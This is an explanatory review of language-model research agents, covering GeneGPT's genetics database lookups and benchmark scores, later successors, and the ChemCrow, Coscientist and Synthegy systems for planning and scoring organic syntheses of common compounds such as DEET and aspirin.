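# Language-model agents that plan scientific research: organic synthesis, materials design and gene prioritisation

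## What a research agent is and what it is asked to do

A research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop. It selects an action, such as a database search, receives the result and uses it to select the next action. Since 2023, chemists, materials scientists and biologists have connected such models to scientific databases, software that plans chemical syntheses and laboratory robots. They use these agents to look up facts about genes, find a way to make a molecule, write instructions for a robot, choose the next experiment, propose new materials and rank the genes most likely to cause a disease.

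### Language models and tool calls

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, that a person or another program supplies. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers that a training algorithm adjusts whenever the model makes a mistake on its training data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

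Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. *GeneGPT* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason models produce plausible but incorrect content. A fluent statement that is false or has no source is usually called a hallucination. In chemistry, it might be a melting point that nobody ever measured.

Training is expensive, and for many tasks a few examples in the prompt can replace it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. If the prompt contains several English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new English sentence, the model translates the new one. Researchers call this in-context learning. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. The model's weights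 don't change, so it loses what it learned from the examples once they are removed from the prompt.

The same technique can teach a model to use other software. A tool call is a request that the model writes for outside software or equipment. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program sends the request and adds the result to that text. In GeneGPT, Jin and colleagues put four worked examples into the prompt, each showing a genetics question, the web address that queries the right database, an arrow, and the database's reply. When the model writes an arrow while working on a new question, the program pauses it, fetches the last web address in the text, pastes in the response and lets the model continue. Because requests to a database or robot pass through the program, its builder can also make it block them.

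An agent needs tools to get database records and instrument readings that did not exist when its model's training ended. Tools also do some tasks more reliably than a model can. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) pointed out that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 or turn a systematic chemical name into a structure, while a calculator and a name converter do both exactly. This second reason is weaker, because it matters less as models get better at arithmetic.

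### The agent loop

Research usually takes a series of tool calls rather than a single lookup, with each call depending on what the last one returned. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) uses this feedback to distinguish an agent from a chat window. An agent's output triggers actions, and their results go back into the text that the model works from next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) uses the same test to exclude fixed automation scripts, which do not adapt when the observations change.

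Many early agents, including ChemCrow, took the layout of their loop from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* compares the loop to cooking, where a cook who finds no salt in the kitchen thinks again and uses soy sauce instead. ChemCrow's version uses the labels Thought, Action, Action Input and Observation.

Suppose a chemist has 13.8 grams of salicylic acid and asks for the maximum amount of aspirin it could produce. The model writes under Thought that it needs the molecular weights of both substances. It then names a tool under Action, such as a molecular-weight lookup, writes "salicylic acid" under Action Input, and stops. The program runs the lookup and writes 138.12 under Observation. A second round does the same for aspirin and returns 180.16. In the third Thought, the model writes that one molecule of salicylic acid becomes one molecule of aspirin, so it sends 13.8 ÷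 138.12 × 180.16 to a calculator. The program writes 18.0 under Observation, and the model answers 18.0 grams. If the first lookup had returned "name not recognised", the model could have tried the synonym 2-hydroxybenzoic acid in the next round, whereas a fixed script could recover this way only if its programmer had foreseen the problem.

The numbers in that answer came from tools, but the one-to-one ratio came from the model's weights and no tool checked it. An agent can therefore still make mistakes in its Thoughts even if its tools are perfect.

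Yao and colleagues' results fit this. They gave PaLM, a Google model, a simple way to search Wikipedia and compared the loop with reasoning alone. The loop did better at checking factual claims (60.9% against 56.3%) but slightly worse on questions that combine facts from several passages (27.4% against 29.4%). They then read 200 runs by hand, half of them failures. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none with them. With the loop, 47% of failures came from bad reasoning, which included getting stuck and repeating the same step, and another 23% came from searches that turned up nothing useful. The sample is small and the model is old, so the percentages will not carry over to current models, but the same kinds of failure are still worth looking for in an agent's log.

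The four labels are mostly historical. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how builders first used prompts to get unchanged models to call tools (2022–23), then trained models on examples of correct calls, and from 2024 turned to reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for what its calls achieve. The loop has remained throughout, but more of the skill now comes from the model's weights and less from the prompt.

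### Reactions, molecules and genes

A chemical reaction turns starting materials into products, as when salicylic acid reacts with acetic anhydride to form aspirin. The yield is the amount of product obtained, as a percentage of the most that was possible, so a chemist who collects 13.5 of a possible 18.0 grams has a yield of 75%. Losses compound over successive steps, so five steps at 80% each give an overall yield of about 33%. A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up itself. Palladium compounds are the usual catalysts for couplings, which are reactions that join two molecular fragments. Couplings appear often in work on chemistry agents because drug makers use them so much.

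Chemists plan a synthesis backwards, a method called retrosynthesis. They start from the target molecule, ask which reaction could have produced it, ask the same about each ingredient, and stop when every remaining ingredient can be bought. Aspirin takes one step, but a complicated drug takes several, each with many options, so the number of possible routes multiplies with every step.

A language model needs a molecule written as text. SMILES is a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of characters, with letters for atoms, "=" for a double bond, brackets for side branches and matching digits where a ring closes. Aspirin is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O. A model that gets most of the characters right may still have written a different substance. For example, CCO is ethanol, while COC, with the same letters in another order, is dimethyl ether, a gas.

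A gene is a stretch of DNA that, in most cases relevant here, carries the instructions for a protein. DNA is a sequence made up of four kinds of chemical letter, and a single-nucleotide polymorphism, or SNP, is a position where people differ by one letter. Databases give each SNP a number. To answer one of Jin and colleagues' test questions, an agent must first find the gene associated with SNP rs1241371358, which is LRRC23, and then look up its function.

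Finding the gene that causes a disease is much harder when nobody knows the answer yet. A genetic study often links a disease to a region of DNA that contains many genes, and testing each one in cells or animals takes months. Gene prioritisation means ranking candidate genes by how likely they are to cause a disease or produce an effect of interest, so that the laboratory can test the most promising ones first.

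### The experimental cycle before language models

Chemists often describe their work as a cycle of design, make, test and analyse. They choose a molecule they expect to have some property, synthesise it, measure the property, and use the result to choose the next molecule. Biologists work similarly when they switch off a gene, measure the cells and pick another gene. The design step alone is difficult because there are so many molecules to choose from. Ramos, Collison and White (2024), in *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, cite an estimate of up to 10<sup>180</sup> possible stable compounds. They divide the jobs for AI into predicting a compound's properties, generating compounds with desired properties, and working out how to make them, with automation as a fourth job that connects the other three.

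Machines carried out the whole research cycle in narrow areas well before language models were involved. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the history from DENDRAL, a program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from instrument data, to his own group's robots Adam and Eve. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran them and revised its hypotheses. Eve did early drug screening, and King counts it as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots run them and the results guide the next choice. *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a mobile robot serving 14 workstations. Text-mining software searched 15,979 papers for candidate light-emitting molecules, and Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that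 chooses each experiment from a model fitted to the results so far, proposed new conditions. Research agents add a general-purpose planner that takes requests in plain English and can work with unfamiliar software by reading its manual. King notes that this reduces the special software each laboratory has to write but demands greater reliability, since a wrong command can damage equipment or hurt someone.

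### Three systems from April 2023

Three preprints from the same month set the pattern for later work. One of them, ChemCrow (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. It planned the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts, and a robotic platform at IBM carried them out.

*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described an agent that searched the web, read equipment manuals and wrote code for laboratory robots. The journal version, published that December as *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), named the agent Coscientist.

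GeneGPT connected Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. It answers questions such as which chromosome a gene is on, and it scored well above the chatbots of the time on a standard test.

None of Coscientist's six tasks involved designing materials, though ChemCrow's makers list materials design among ChemCrow's uses. Coscientist's physical experiments were two palladium-catalysed couplings of organic molecules, some exercises with a liquid handler (a robot that pipettes) and a run on a caffeine sample at a cloud laboratory, which carries out experiments sent to it as code. Its optimisation task used yields that other chemists had already published. Google's Co-Scientist is a different system that generates and ranks biomedical hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues,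 2026) presented it three years after Coscientist.

One of GeneGPT's tasks is to name the genes related to a given disease. This looks like gene prioritisation but differs from it, because GeneGPT searches a catalogue of links that researchers have already recorded. Researchers who prioritise genes hope to find ones that nobody has yet connected to the disease, and the catalogue does not contain those.

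### Three senses of autonomy

Papers on research agents use "autonomous" to mean at least three things: choosing the goal, planning the steps towards it, and operating equipment without human hands. A system can do any one of these without the others. GeneGPT plans its own chain of database queries, but a person asks the question and it operates no equipment. Eve ran its own experiments with robots, but people had fixed the screening tests and drug targets in advance. Google's Co-Scientist comes closer to choosing goals because it proposes hypotheses, but King points out that it has no fully automated way to test them physically.

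King grades autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much people intervene. At level 3 the system selects and runs experiments within a question that people have set, and at level 4 it comes up with subsidiary questions of its own. He separates autonomy from capability, since a level 3 system may make an important discovery and a level 5 system may produce trivial work. A single level doesn't show which tasks people did. King's table rates the laboratory automation of Coscientist and ChemCrow as "full", but Boiko and colleagues call their Coscientist setup "not yet fully automated" because people moved the plates by hand. They add that no human made any of the decisions, though their abstract uses the term "(semi-)autonomous". In the coupling experiments, people chose the two reactions and stocked the reagents, the model picked among those reagents and wrote the code, and the robot did the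 pipetting.

That division of labour is still common. According to the February 2026 review *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most catalyst studies that use language models are still demonstrations on constrained tasks with substantial human oversight. It can also be unclear whether a choice belongs to the goal or the plan. Bran and colleagues asked ChemCrow for "an insect repellent", and the agent chose the compound DEET. Had they asked for DEET by name, the same synthesis would have involved no choice of target, so how much of the goal an agent chooses depends partly on how specific the request is.

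## Looking up facts in scientific databases

The simplest job for a research agent is to look up a recorded fact. Many recorded facts about genetics are in the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), which any program can query by sending a web address that contains the query. GeneGPT prompts a language model to write these addresses. Later systems have outperformed it, but its full prompt is public and its errors have been classified by type, so it is still a useful example of how lookups work and fail.

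### How GeneGPT runs a query

NCBI's query system covers 38 databases and accepts three main kinds of request. A search takes a term, such as a gene's name, and returns the ID numbers of matching records. A fetch takes ID numbers and returns the full records, while a summary request returns shorter versions. Answering a question written in words therefore usually takes two calls, one to find the ID numbers and one to retrieve the records. Each request's URL also specifies the database, the maximum number of results and the format of the reply.

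Looking up a DNA sequence requires a separate tool, BLAST, which compares the sequence with a database of known ones and lists the closest matches. The comparison takes a while, so BLAST also works in two calls. The first submits the sequence and returns a request ID, and the second uses that ID to collect the result.

GeneGPT's prompt has four parts: an instruction to answer genomic questions with NCBI's tools, documentation on how to write the requests, four worked examples, and the user's question. One example asks for the official symbol of a gene that some databases list as LMP10. The search returns three ID numbers, and the fetch returns a mouse gene, a human gene called PSMB10 that has LMP10 among its aliases, and an outdated record that NCBI has replaced with the human one. The example ends with the answer, "PSMB10". It shows the format of the calls and also that the model has to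 pick the human entry from a list in which the mouse comes first.

In Jin and colleagues' system, each time Codex writes an arrow ("->"), the program sends a request and pastes in the reply. A blank line ends the run, and the program then takes whatever follows the word "Answer" as the answer.

In one example, the model uses two calls to find the function of the gene associated with SNP rs1241371358. It first writes the smaller question of which gene this SNP is associated with. It then writes a summary request to the SNP database with the number 1241371358, followed by an arrow. The program pastes in the record, which lists the gene LRRC23, and the model writes that as its first answer.

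The second question is what LRRC23 does. The model would normally have to search for the gene's ID number, but the SNP record already contains it (10233), so the model uses it directly in a summary request to the gene database. It takes its answer from the reply: "Predicted to be active in cytosol" (the fluid inside a cell). None of the examples in the prompt skips the search.

Small formatting errors can cause a lookup to fail. The database requires the SNP's number without the letters "rs", and GeneGPT made its only mistake in locating SNPs when it included those letters in a request.

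### The GeneTuring scores

GeneTuring is a benchmark of short genetics questions with known answers. Jin and colleagues tested GeneGPT on nine of its tasks, with 50 questions each, and compared the results with published scores for other models. These included the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could not look anything up, and the new Bing, a search engine whose language model could read web pages. The GeneGPT scores below are for its best version, whose prompt contains two worked examples and no documentation.

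| Task | GeneGPT | New Bing | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official symbol for a gene alias | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Official symbol for a database code | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Gene associated with a SNP | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chromosome of a gene | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Chromosome of a SNP | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Genes related to a disease | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Whether a gene codes for a protein | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
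| Place of a DNA sequence in the human genome | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Species a DNA sequence comes from | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Most of the marks GeneGPT lost on placing DNA in the human genome, which looks like its worst task, come from the way the task was set. An answer with the right chromosome but the wrong position earned half a point. The error counts fit one exact answer, 42 answers with only the chromosome right and seven failures, which gives a score of 0.44. Positions differ between versions of the human genome, called assemblies, because each numbers the letters differently. GeneTuring did not specify which assembly to use. In the worked example for this task, the last letter of a 128-letter sequence is at position 89,712,685 of chromosome 15 in one assembly and 85,572,494 in another, but the expected answer puts it at 91,950,932.

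GeneGPT did worse than Bing on disease genes. In 15 of its 20 errors on this task, it searched the gene database when it should have searched OMIM, a catalogue of genetic diseases. The two-example prompt never mentions OMIM, which probably explains most of these errors. With the full prompt, which includes an OMIM example, GeneGPT scored 0.76, still below Bing's 0.84. Jin and colleagues suspect that Bing did well because so many web pages discuss what genes do.

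The models were not graded or prompted in the same way. Jin and colleagues took the other models' scores from the original GeneTuring paper, whose authors graded by hand and may have accepted near misses. A script graded GeneGPT and mostly required exact matches, which put it at a disadvantage. But GeneGPT also had an advantage, because its prompt contained a worked example from the benchmark for two of the nine tasks (four with the full prompt), and the other models had none. Neither difference could plausibly account for a gap of 0.39. A bigger limitation is that ChatGPT had no database to consult, so its score of 0.12 mostly shows how badly models of that time recalled database entries.

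### Worked examples, longer chains and errors

Jin and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them one at a time and then trying each one alone. With documentation alone, GeneGPT failed every task. With only the LMP10 example, it did about as well as with the full prompt on everything except DNA sequences, for which the BLAST example alone was enough. Using just these two examples raised the average score from 0.80 to 0.83.

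That rise deserves little weight because nearly all of it comes from one yes-or-no task, deciding whether a gene codes for a protein, where the score went from 0.76 to 1.00. The stronger finding is that Codex could generalise from one example of a search and fetch to databases and questions that the example did not cover. Not every model can do this. In *Beyond GeneGPT*, Chen, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2025) tested full and two-example prompts on Qwen2.5, an openly available model. With the shorter prompt, the 72-billion-parameter version's score fell only from 0.838 to 0.813, but the 32-billion-parameter version's score fell to 0.467.

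GeneTuring's questions each need a single step of reasoning. Jin and colleagues wrote GeneHop to test longer chains, with three tasks of 50 questions each. The first is the SNP-to-function task above. The second is to find where the genes linked to a given disease are located, and the third is to give other names for the gene that contains a given DNA sequence. GeneGPT averaged 0.50 across the three tasks and Bing averaged 0.24. Bing scored slightly higher on the disease task (0.71 against 0.67), mostly because it found pages that already listed both the disease and the location, but it scored zero on the other two. In one disease question, GeneGPT made four calls in a row, although no example in its prompt has more than two.

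The errors cluster by task:

- On SNP functions, all 29 errors came from reading the reply badly. The model often copied out the gene's family and left out what the gene does, which earned half a point.
- On sequences and gene names, 30 of 38 errors were calls with wrong arguments.
- On gene locations, the model made the right call all 17 times it failed, but the reply did not contain the answer. NCBI's gene database has no entry for AC093802.1, for instance.

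A better model could fix the first two problems, but fixing the third requires another database. Two years later, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with different models and a different design. They also counted 17 gene-location errors, all from missing information.

### What replaced GeneGPT

OpenAI has since withdrawn Codex, so nobody can rerun GeneGPT as its makers did. The rule of stopping at an arrow also worked poorly with a newer chat model, GPT-4o-mini. When Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) tried this combination in *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, the model often failed to write its calls in the expected format, and the system got stuck in loops. With the Thought and Action layout from *ReAct*, the same model averaged 0.78 over the nine tasks, against 0.67 with GeneGPT's original layout. Their own system, GenomAgent, divides the work among several agents and queries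 two sources besides NCBI. It scored 0.93 at about a fifth of the cost of GeneGPT's best version, though they say they cannot tell which of their changes produced the gain.

Chen and colleagues also split the job up, so that one part of their system chooses the tool, another writes the request, and a third decides whether the reply is enough to answer the question. This raised the GeneHop average to 0.83, but the average dropped to 0.79 when they used a larger model to write the requests. The smaller model went through every step, while the larger one tended to take shortcuts, such as reading a gene's location straight from the disease record, where the information was incomplete. GeneGPT's shortcut with LRRC23 was harmless only because the first reply happened to include the ID number it needed.

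*Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (Hong and Trejo Banos, 2025) gives the model much less to do. The model classifies the question, and the program retrieves a plan that people wrote for that type. Ordinary code sends the requests. The model's only other tasks are to extract the gene name or sequence from the question, find the relevant part of the reply and word the answer. Models of 3 to 10 billion parameters scored roughly 85–97% on the nine GeneTuring tasks. One with 7 billion scored 97.4%, practically the same as the 97.5% of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the strongest commercial models. Scores fell sharply below 3 billion parameters, and a model with 1 billion scored 39%.

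These percentages aren't directly comparable with GeneGPT's 0.83, because Hong and Trejo Banos corrected the answer key. They fixed the genome assembly, which removed the half-point ceiling on DNA placement, updated some outdated answers and excluded the 2% of questions they could not reconcile. But they also ran GeneGPT's method on many of the same models, and its scores fell and became erratic as the models got smaller. So the fixed plans help, because people have already made the decisions that an agent would otherwise make. For these nine types of question, Hong and Trejo Banos also wrote a version that needs no language model. A laboratory that asks the same few questions thousands of times should probably use fixed plans like these. They won't help with a question that nobody planned for, and Hong and Trejo Banos expect the sorting step to become less reliable as the number of question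 types grows.

Training is another way to make a small model reliable. In *BioTool*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,040 questions, each paired with the correct call, covering 34 tools from the NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt databases. A program first generated calls and ran them, a language model then wrote questions that the replies would answer, and people with a background in bioinformatics checked the results. The team trained small models on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

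The score measures how similar the retrieved text is to the text that the correct call retrieves, and a failed call scores zero. A trained model with 4 billion parameters scored 93.6. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working from instructions and examples in its prompt, scored 81.4, and GPT-5.1 scored 55.4. For example, on a question about goats, Claude entered the species as "goat", which Ensembl rejected, while the trained model wrote "capra_hircus", the form of the Latin name that Ensembl requires.

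This advantage is real, but it consists largely of knowing the conventions of particular tools. When Gao and colleagues tested the model on functions it had not seen in training, it scored 84.1, barely above the 83.5 of GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming. The test also allows only one call per question. An agent that could make repeated calls would have seen Ensembl's error message about "goat" and could have tried again.

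Other mistakes produce no error message. If a call to compare genes across species omits the species, Ensembl returns data for an organism the user did not ask about. A loop catches this mistake only if something checks the organism in the reply.

### Database, web search or memory

An agent that needs a fact can query a database, search the web or rely on what its model remembers. The revised GeneTuring benchmark compares these options most directly, although the models tested date from 2024. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, expanded the benchmark to 16 tasks of 100 questions and graded 48,000 answers by hand. They tested GPT-4o from memory, with web access, and as SeqSnap, a version they connected to NCBI.

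Web access raised GPT-4o's accuracy at converting database codes such as ENSG00000215251 into gene symbols from 1% to 99%. It made almost no difference on questions about SNPs, because few pages mention any particular rare SNP. SeqSnap answered every question about SNP locations and SNP-associated genes correctly. It also identified the right chromosome for 92% of human DNA sequences, compared with 91% for GeneGPT rebuilt on GPT-3.5. GeneGPT had previously scored 0.44 on this task, but this evaluation required only the chromosome.

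Database access helps an agent only with the questions it sends to the database. SeqSnap did badly at converting gene codes, a very easy lookup, probably because its builders had set up database calls for sequences and SNPs but not for gene names.

Language models tend to give no warning when they recall a fact wrongly. Shang and colleagues found that models often said when they could not match a DNA sequence, but when they could not identify a gene code, they usually made up a symbol instead of saying so. *PRAXIS* (2026), which describes a set of agents for biology, reports that 13 of 30 drug records contained errors when identifiers recalled by a model were checked against the databases. The model could recall a drug's name and the literature about it but still confuse its record with that of a closely related form. An agent can rely on memory to decide what to search for, but identifiers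 it recalls should be looked up before use.

Web search works best for facts that many pages repeat, and much worse for facts that appear only in a specialised database. For *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) wrote 86 questions that require specific records from such databases. These remained among the hardest in the benchmark, even for leading models that could search the web and run code. Search can also make a test look easier than it is. Hong and Trejo Banos had to forbid search when they tested models without tools, because GeneTuring's questions and answers are on the web.

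Database calls are the best choice for exact identifiers, SNPs and sequences, and for anything a person will want to trace later, because the log contains both the request and the reply. Their most troublesome failure is an incomplete reply that looks complete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 such cases across 15 biological resources that agents can reach through a shared toolkit called ToolUniverse. Of these, 52 arose in the database's interface for programs and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. For example, the website of one antimicrobial peptide database shows the probability that each peptide kills microbes, but the database omits this figure from its replies to programs. The agent generally reported explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often gave no warning when a list might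 have been cut short. Singh and colleagues looked specifically for suspected faults, so the 91 cases don't show how often such failures occur. They also used a small model, and a stronger one might have reported possible gaps more often, though it still could not have reported a missing field that it had no way of knowing about.

GeneGPT was vulnerable to the same problem. It often requested only the first five or ten results, which is safe if the best match comes first. When Chen and colleagues asked for the chromosome of the gene RGS16, their model did not request sorting by relevance. Less relevant records appeared above the right one, so a short list of results could miss it.

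Incomplete search results are easy to detect because NCBI's reply includes the total number of matches as well as the IDs it returns. The program that runs the agent can compare that total with the number of IDs and add a warning to the text the model reads whenever some are missing, so the check doesn't depend on the model. When an agent is collecting candidate genes to rank, a gene whose record is missing will be left out of the ranking.

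## Planning an organic synthesis

An agent's plan for making a new molecule can't be checked against an existing record, as a gene lookup can, and a mistake may become apparent only after days in the laboratory. Planning a synthesis also involves more steps than looking up a gene, because the agent has to identify the target, search for a route to it, check that the starting materials are for sale, choose the reaction conditions and write a procedure.

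### Where a plan can go wrong

To identify the target, the agent turns a name such as "DEET" into a structure, usually written in SMILES. If the structure is wrong, the rest of the plan will be for a different molecule.

Most planning software automates retrosynthesis with two programs. A single-step model suggests reactions that could have produced a given molecule, and a search algorithm selects which branch to explore next, checking ingredients against a catalogue of purchasable compounds. AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner used in two of the systems below, works this way. *RetroAgent* (2026) points out that a bad early choice can lead the search to a region with no feasible route.

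The finished route can still contain an invented reaction that doesn't happen as written. It can also include a step that isn't selective, so that a reagent attacks the wrong part of a molecule or gives a mixture. In an example from Boiko and colleagues, making nitroaniline by adding the nitro group directly produces a mixture with very little of the wanted compound, even though the step looks right on paper. The route may also call for a reagent that nobody sells or that the laboratory can't use. Even if all the reactions are sound, someone still has to choose solvents, temperatures, times and quantities.

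### ChemCrow's tools and the DEET run

ChemCrow covers all of these steps with existing software. Bran and colleagues count 18 tools, although their methods section describes 19:

| Group | Tools |
|---|---|
| General | Web search; literature search; running Python code; asking the user a question |
| Molecules | Name to SMILES; name to registry number; price; molecular weight; similarity of two molecules; small changes to a molecule; reactive groups in a molecule; patent check |
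| Safety | Controlled chemicals; explosives; safety summary |
| Reactions | Naming a reaction; predicting its product; planning a route; running the synthesis on a robot |

The name tool searches a supplier's catalogue first, then the public database PubChem, and finally falls back on a program that converts systematic names by rule. The price tool checks whether a molecule is in ZINC20, a database of purchasable compounds, and then queries the supplier for the lowest price. The supplier query is useful because the ZINC20 check relies on a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a molecule as present when it isn't. One of ChemCrow's test tasks depended on the price tool, because the agent had to find a molecule similar to paracetamol and plan a synthesis only if the molecule cost more than $200 or was not for sale.

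IBM's software plans the route. For each retrosynthesis step, a model translates the product's SMILES into the ingredients' SMILES. A search algorithm links these steps into a route, and another model adds solvents and conditions and lists the actions a robot should perform.

For the insect repellent, GPT-4 used a search tool to find DEET and the name tool to get its structure, CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1. A check for controlled and explosive substances ran automatically. The planner then split the molecule at the bond between the nitrogen and the C(=O) group, which gave two simple ingredients, diethylamine and 3-methylbenzoyl chloride.

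In Bran and colleagues' published procedure, the robot mixed these in dichloromethane, a common solvent, stirred them at 25 °C for an hour and washed the mixture with water. The platform's software sometimes rejects a draft procedure, for example because it uses too little solvent, and ChemCrow can correct it before the run. A mass spectrometer, which weighs molecules, showed a peak at 192.14. DEET with an added proton should appear at 192.

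GPT-4 chose DEET and called the tools in a sensible order, while IBM's planner supplied the route and conditions. Bran and colleagues say that a person with the same tools would likely get the same result by using them one at a time. They also say it would be unreasonable to expect ChemCrow to outperform the planning tools it depends on.

### What four known molecules can show

The other three syntheses began with requests for a thiourea catalyst, a small organic molecule. ChemCrow picked three known ones, named after the chemists Schreiner, Ricci and Takemoto. The robot made each by combining a different amine with the same isothiocyanate. All four of ChemCrow's robot syntheses took a single step, so none tested whether it could plan a long route.

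Bran and colleagues identified the four products by mass and reported no yields. The yield of DEET was probably mediocre. The reaction releases hydrogen chloride, which reacts with one molecule of diethylamine for every molecule of DEET formed, and the procedure includes no other base to absorb it. With 4.1 millimoles of the amine and 3.2 of the other ingredient, the amine would run out at about 2 millimoles of DEET, or roughly 64% of the maximum. A chemist who wanted a good yield would have used more amine or added a base.

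Measuring mass also can't distinguish a molecule from its mirror image. Takemoto's catalyst works as intended only in one of its two mirror-image forms, and the procedure doesn't specify which form of the starting amine the robot used. The published amounts for that catalyst and for Schreiner's are also inconsistent. For example, 0.4 millilitres of a one-molar solution contains 0.4 millimoles, but the procedure lists 4. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but readers can't work out the proportions from the text.

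Known targets are good for testing whether the parts of a system work together. A chemist can see at once if the structure is wrong or the route is silly, and the robot's product can be checked against a known mass. They are a much weaker test of planning, because the routes are already in the literature and may be in the training data of both the language model and the planner. For example, the chemists who graded the answers for DEET preferred the plan that GPT-4 wrote without tools. The tools helped most where the model's memory was poor. For Takemoto's catalyst, GPT-4 alone proposed six stages, several of them unnecessary, and missed the target, while ChemCrow found the single step.

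Larger tests have the same problem. According to Lin (2026), many language models do well on USPTO-50K, a standard set of reactions from patents, because test reactions leaked into their training data. Their scores drop significantly on a stricter set, URSA-expert-2026. Lin has an interest in this result because he co-wrote *URSA* (Zagribelnyy, Ilin and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the URSA benchmark, and he presents a new model that does best on both sets. Still, leakage is a plausible explanation, and a planner's score on old patent reactions should count for little without a test on new ones.

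### Coscientist's seven compounds

Boiko and colleagues tested planning without a laboratory or a route-search program. They asked several models for detailed syntheses of seven compounds: acetaminophen (paracetamol), aspirin, nitroaniline, phenolphthalein, ibuprofen, ethyl acetate and benzoic acid. Two versions of Coscientist's search module, one based on GPT-4 and one on GPT-3.5, could read web pages. The other models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and the open model Falcon-40B, answered without web access.

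Boiko and colleagues gave each answer a score from 1 to 5:

- 5: very detailed and chemically accurate
- 4: detailed and accurate, but without quantities
- 3: correct chemistry without a step-by-step procedure
- 2: extremely vague or unfeasible
- 1: incorrect, or did not follow the instructions

Scores below 3 counted as failures. GPT-4 with web search scored 5 in every trial for acetaminophen, aspirin, nitroaniline and phenolphthalein. It was also the only model to reach 3 for ibuprofen, which every model without search got wrong. It scored lower than some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, possibly because these compounds are so common.

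The scale combines chemical correctness, which separates a 2 from a 3, with detail, which is all that separates a 3 from a 5. A score of 1 could mean bad chemistry or bad formatting, and formatting was the main reason GPT-3.5 with search lagged behind. Boiko and colleagues tried to make the scale more formal but say that scoring remained subjective, so other graders might have given different marks.

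The nitroaniline result is the most informative because the obvious reaction is unselective. Among the models working from memory, only GPT-4 avoided that reaction, and only sometimes. The version with search avoided it every time, presumably because a web page gave a better route. Search therefore helps a chemist who needs a standard compound, but only if someone has published the synthesis. For multi-step syntheses, Boiko and colleagues recommend connecting the agent to a reaction database such as Reaxys or SciFinder.

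### A language model as judge of routes

Conventional search has the opposite weakness. It can find hundreds of routes to a molecule nobody has made, but it is poor at strategic choices, such as which ring to build first or when to protect a sensitive group. In *Chemical reasoning in LLMs unlocks steerable synthesis planning and reaction mechanism elucidation*, Bran, Neukomm and colleagues (2025) present Synthegy, which keeps the search and adds a language model to judge the resulting routes. *Matter* published the work in April 2026.

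The chemist supplies a target molecule and a request in plain English, such as "early imidazole ring formation". AiZynthFinder generates a varied set of routes, and a program writes each one as text, with the SMILES of every molecule and the order of the reactions. The language model goes through the reactions in each route, explains how well the route fits the request and scores it out of 10. The program then sorts the routes by score.

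Synthegy mainly addresses routes that ignore strategy and selectivity. Its language model never writes a structure, so it can't add an invented reaction, but it can still approve a bad one that AiZynthFinder proposed. AiZynthFinder also still has to ensure that the starting materials are for sale.

To test the judging, the team wrote a script for each pair of target and request to calculate the correct score. When the request is for early ring formation, the script finds the ring-forming reaction and gives a higher score the further it is from the final product. The team measured how closely each model's scores followed the script's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's newest model in early 2025, did best. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, did no better than chance even on short routes. On the hardest target, with routes of up to 50 reactions, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pick out suitable routes,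 and it was far from reliable. Models tended to lump several reactions together or mistake a reaction's position in the sequence.

A related test in the same paper helps show how well a model could catch invented reactions. Chemists explain a reaction as a series of small electron movements, and the models had to score one correct movement and five wrong ones. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the correct movement highest every time in the three easiest of 12 reactions, but only 42% of the time in the hardest. A model this accurate, used as a judge, would catch many impossible steps in familiar chemistry but fewer in unusual chemistry, where a planner is also more likely to make mistakes. Newer models are probably better at this.

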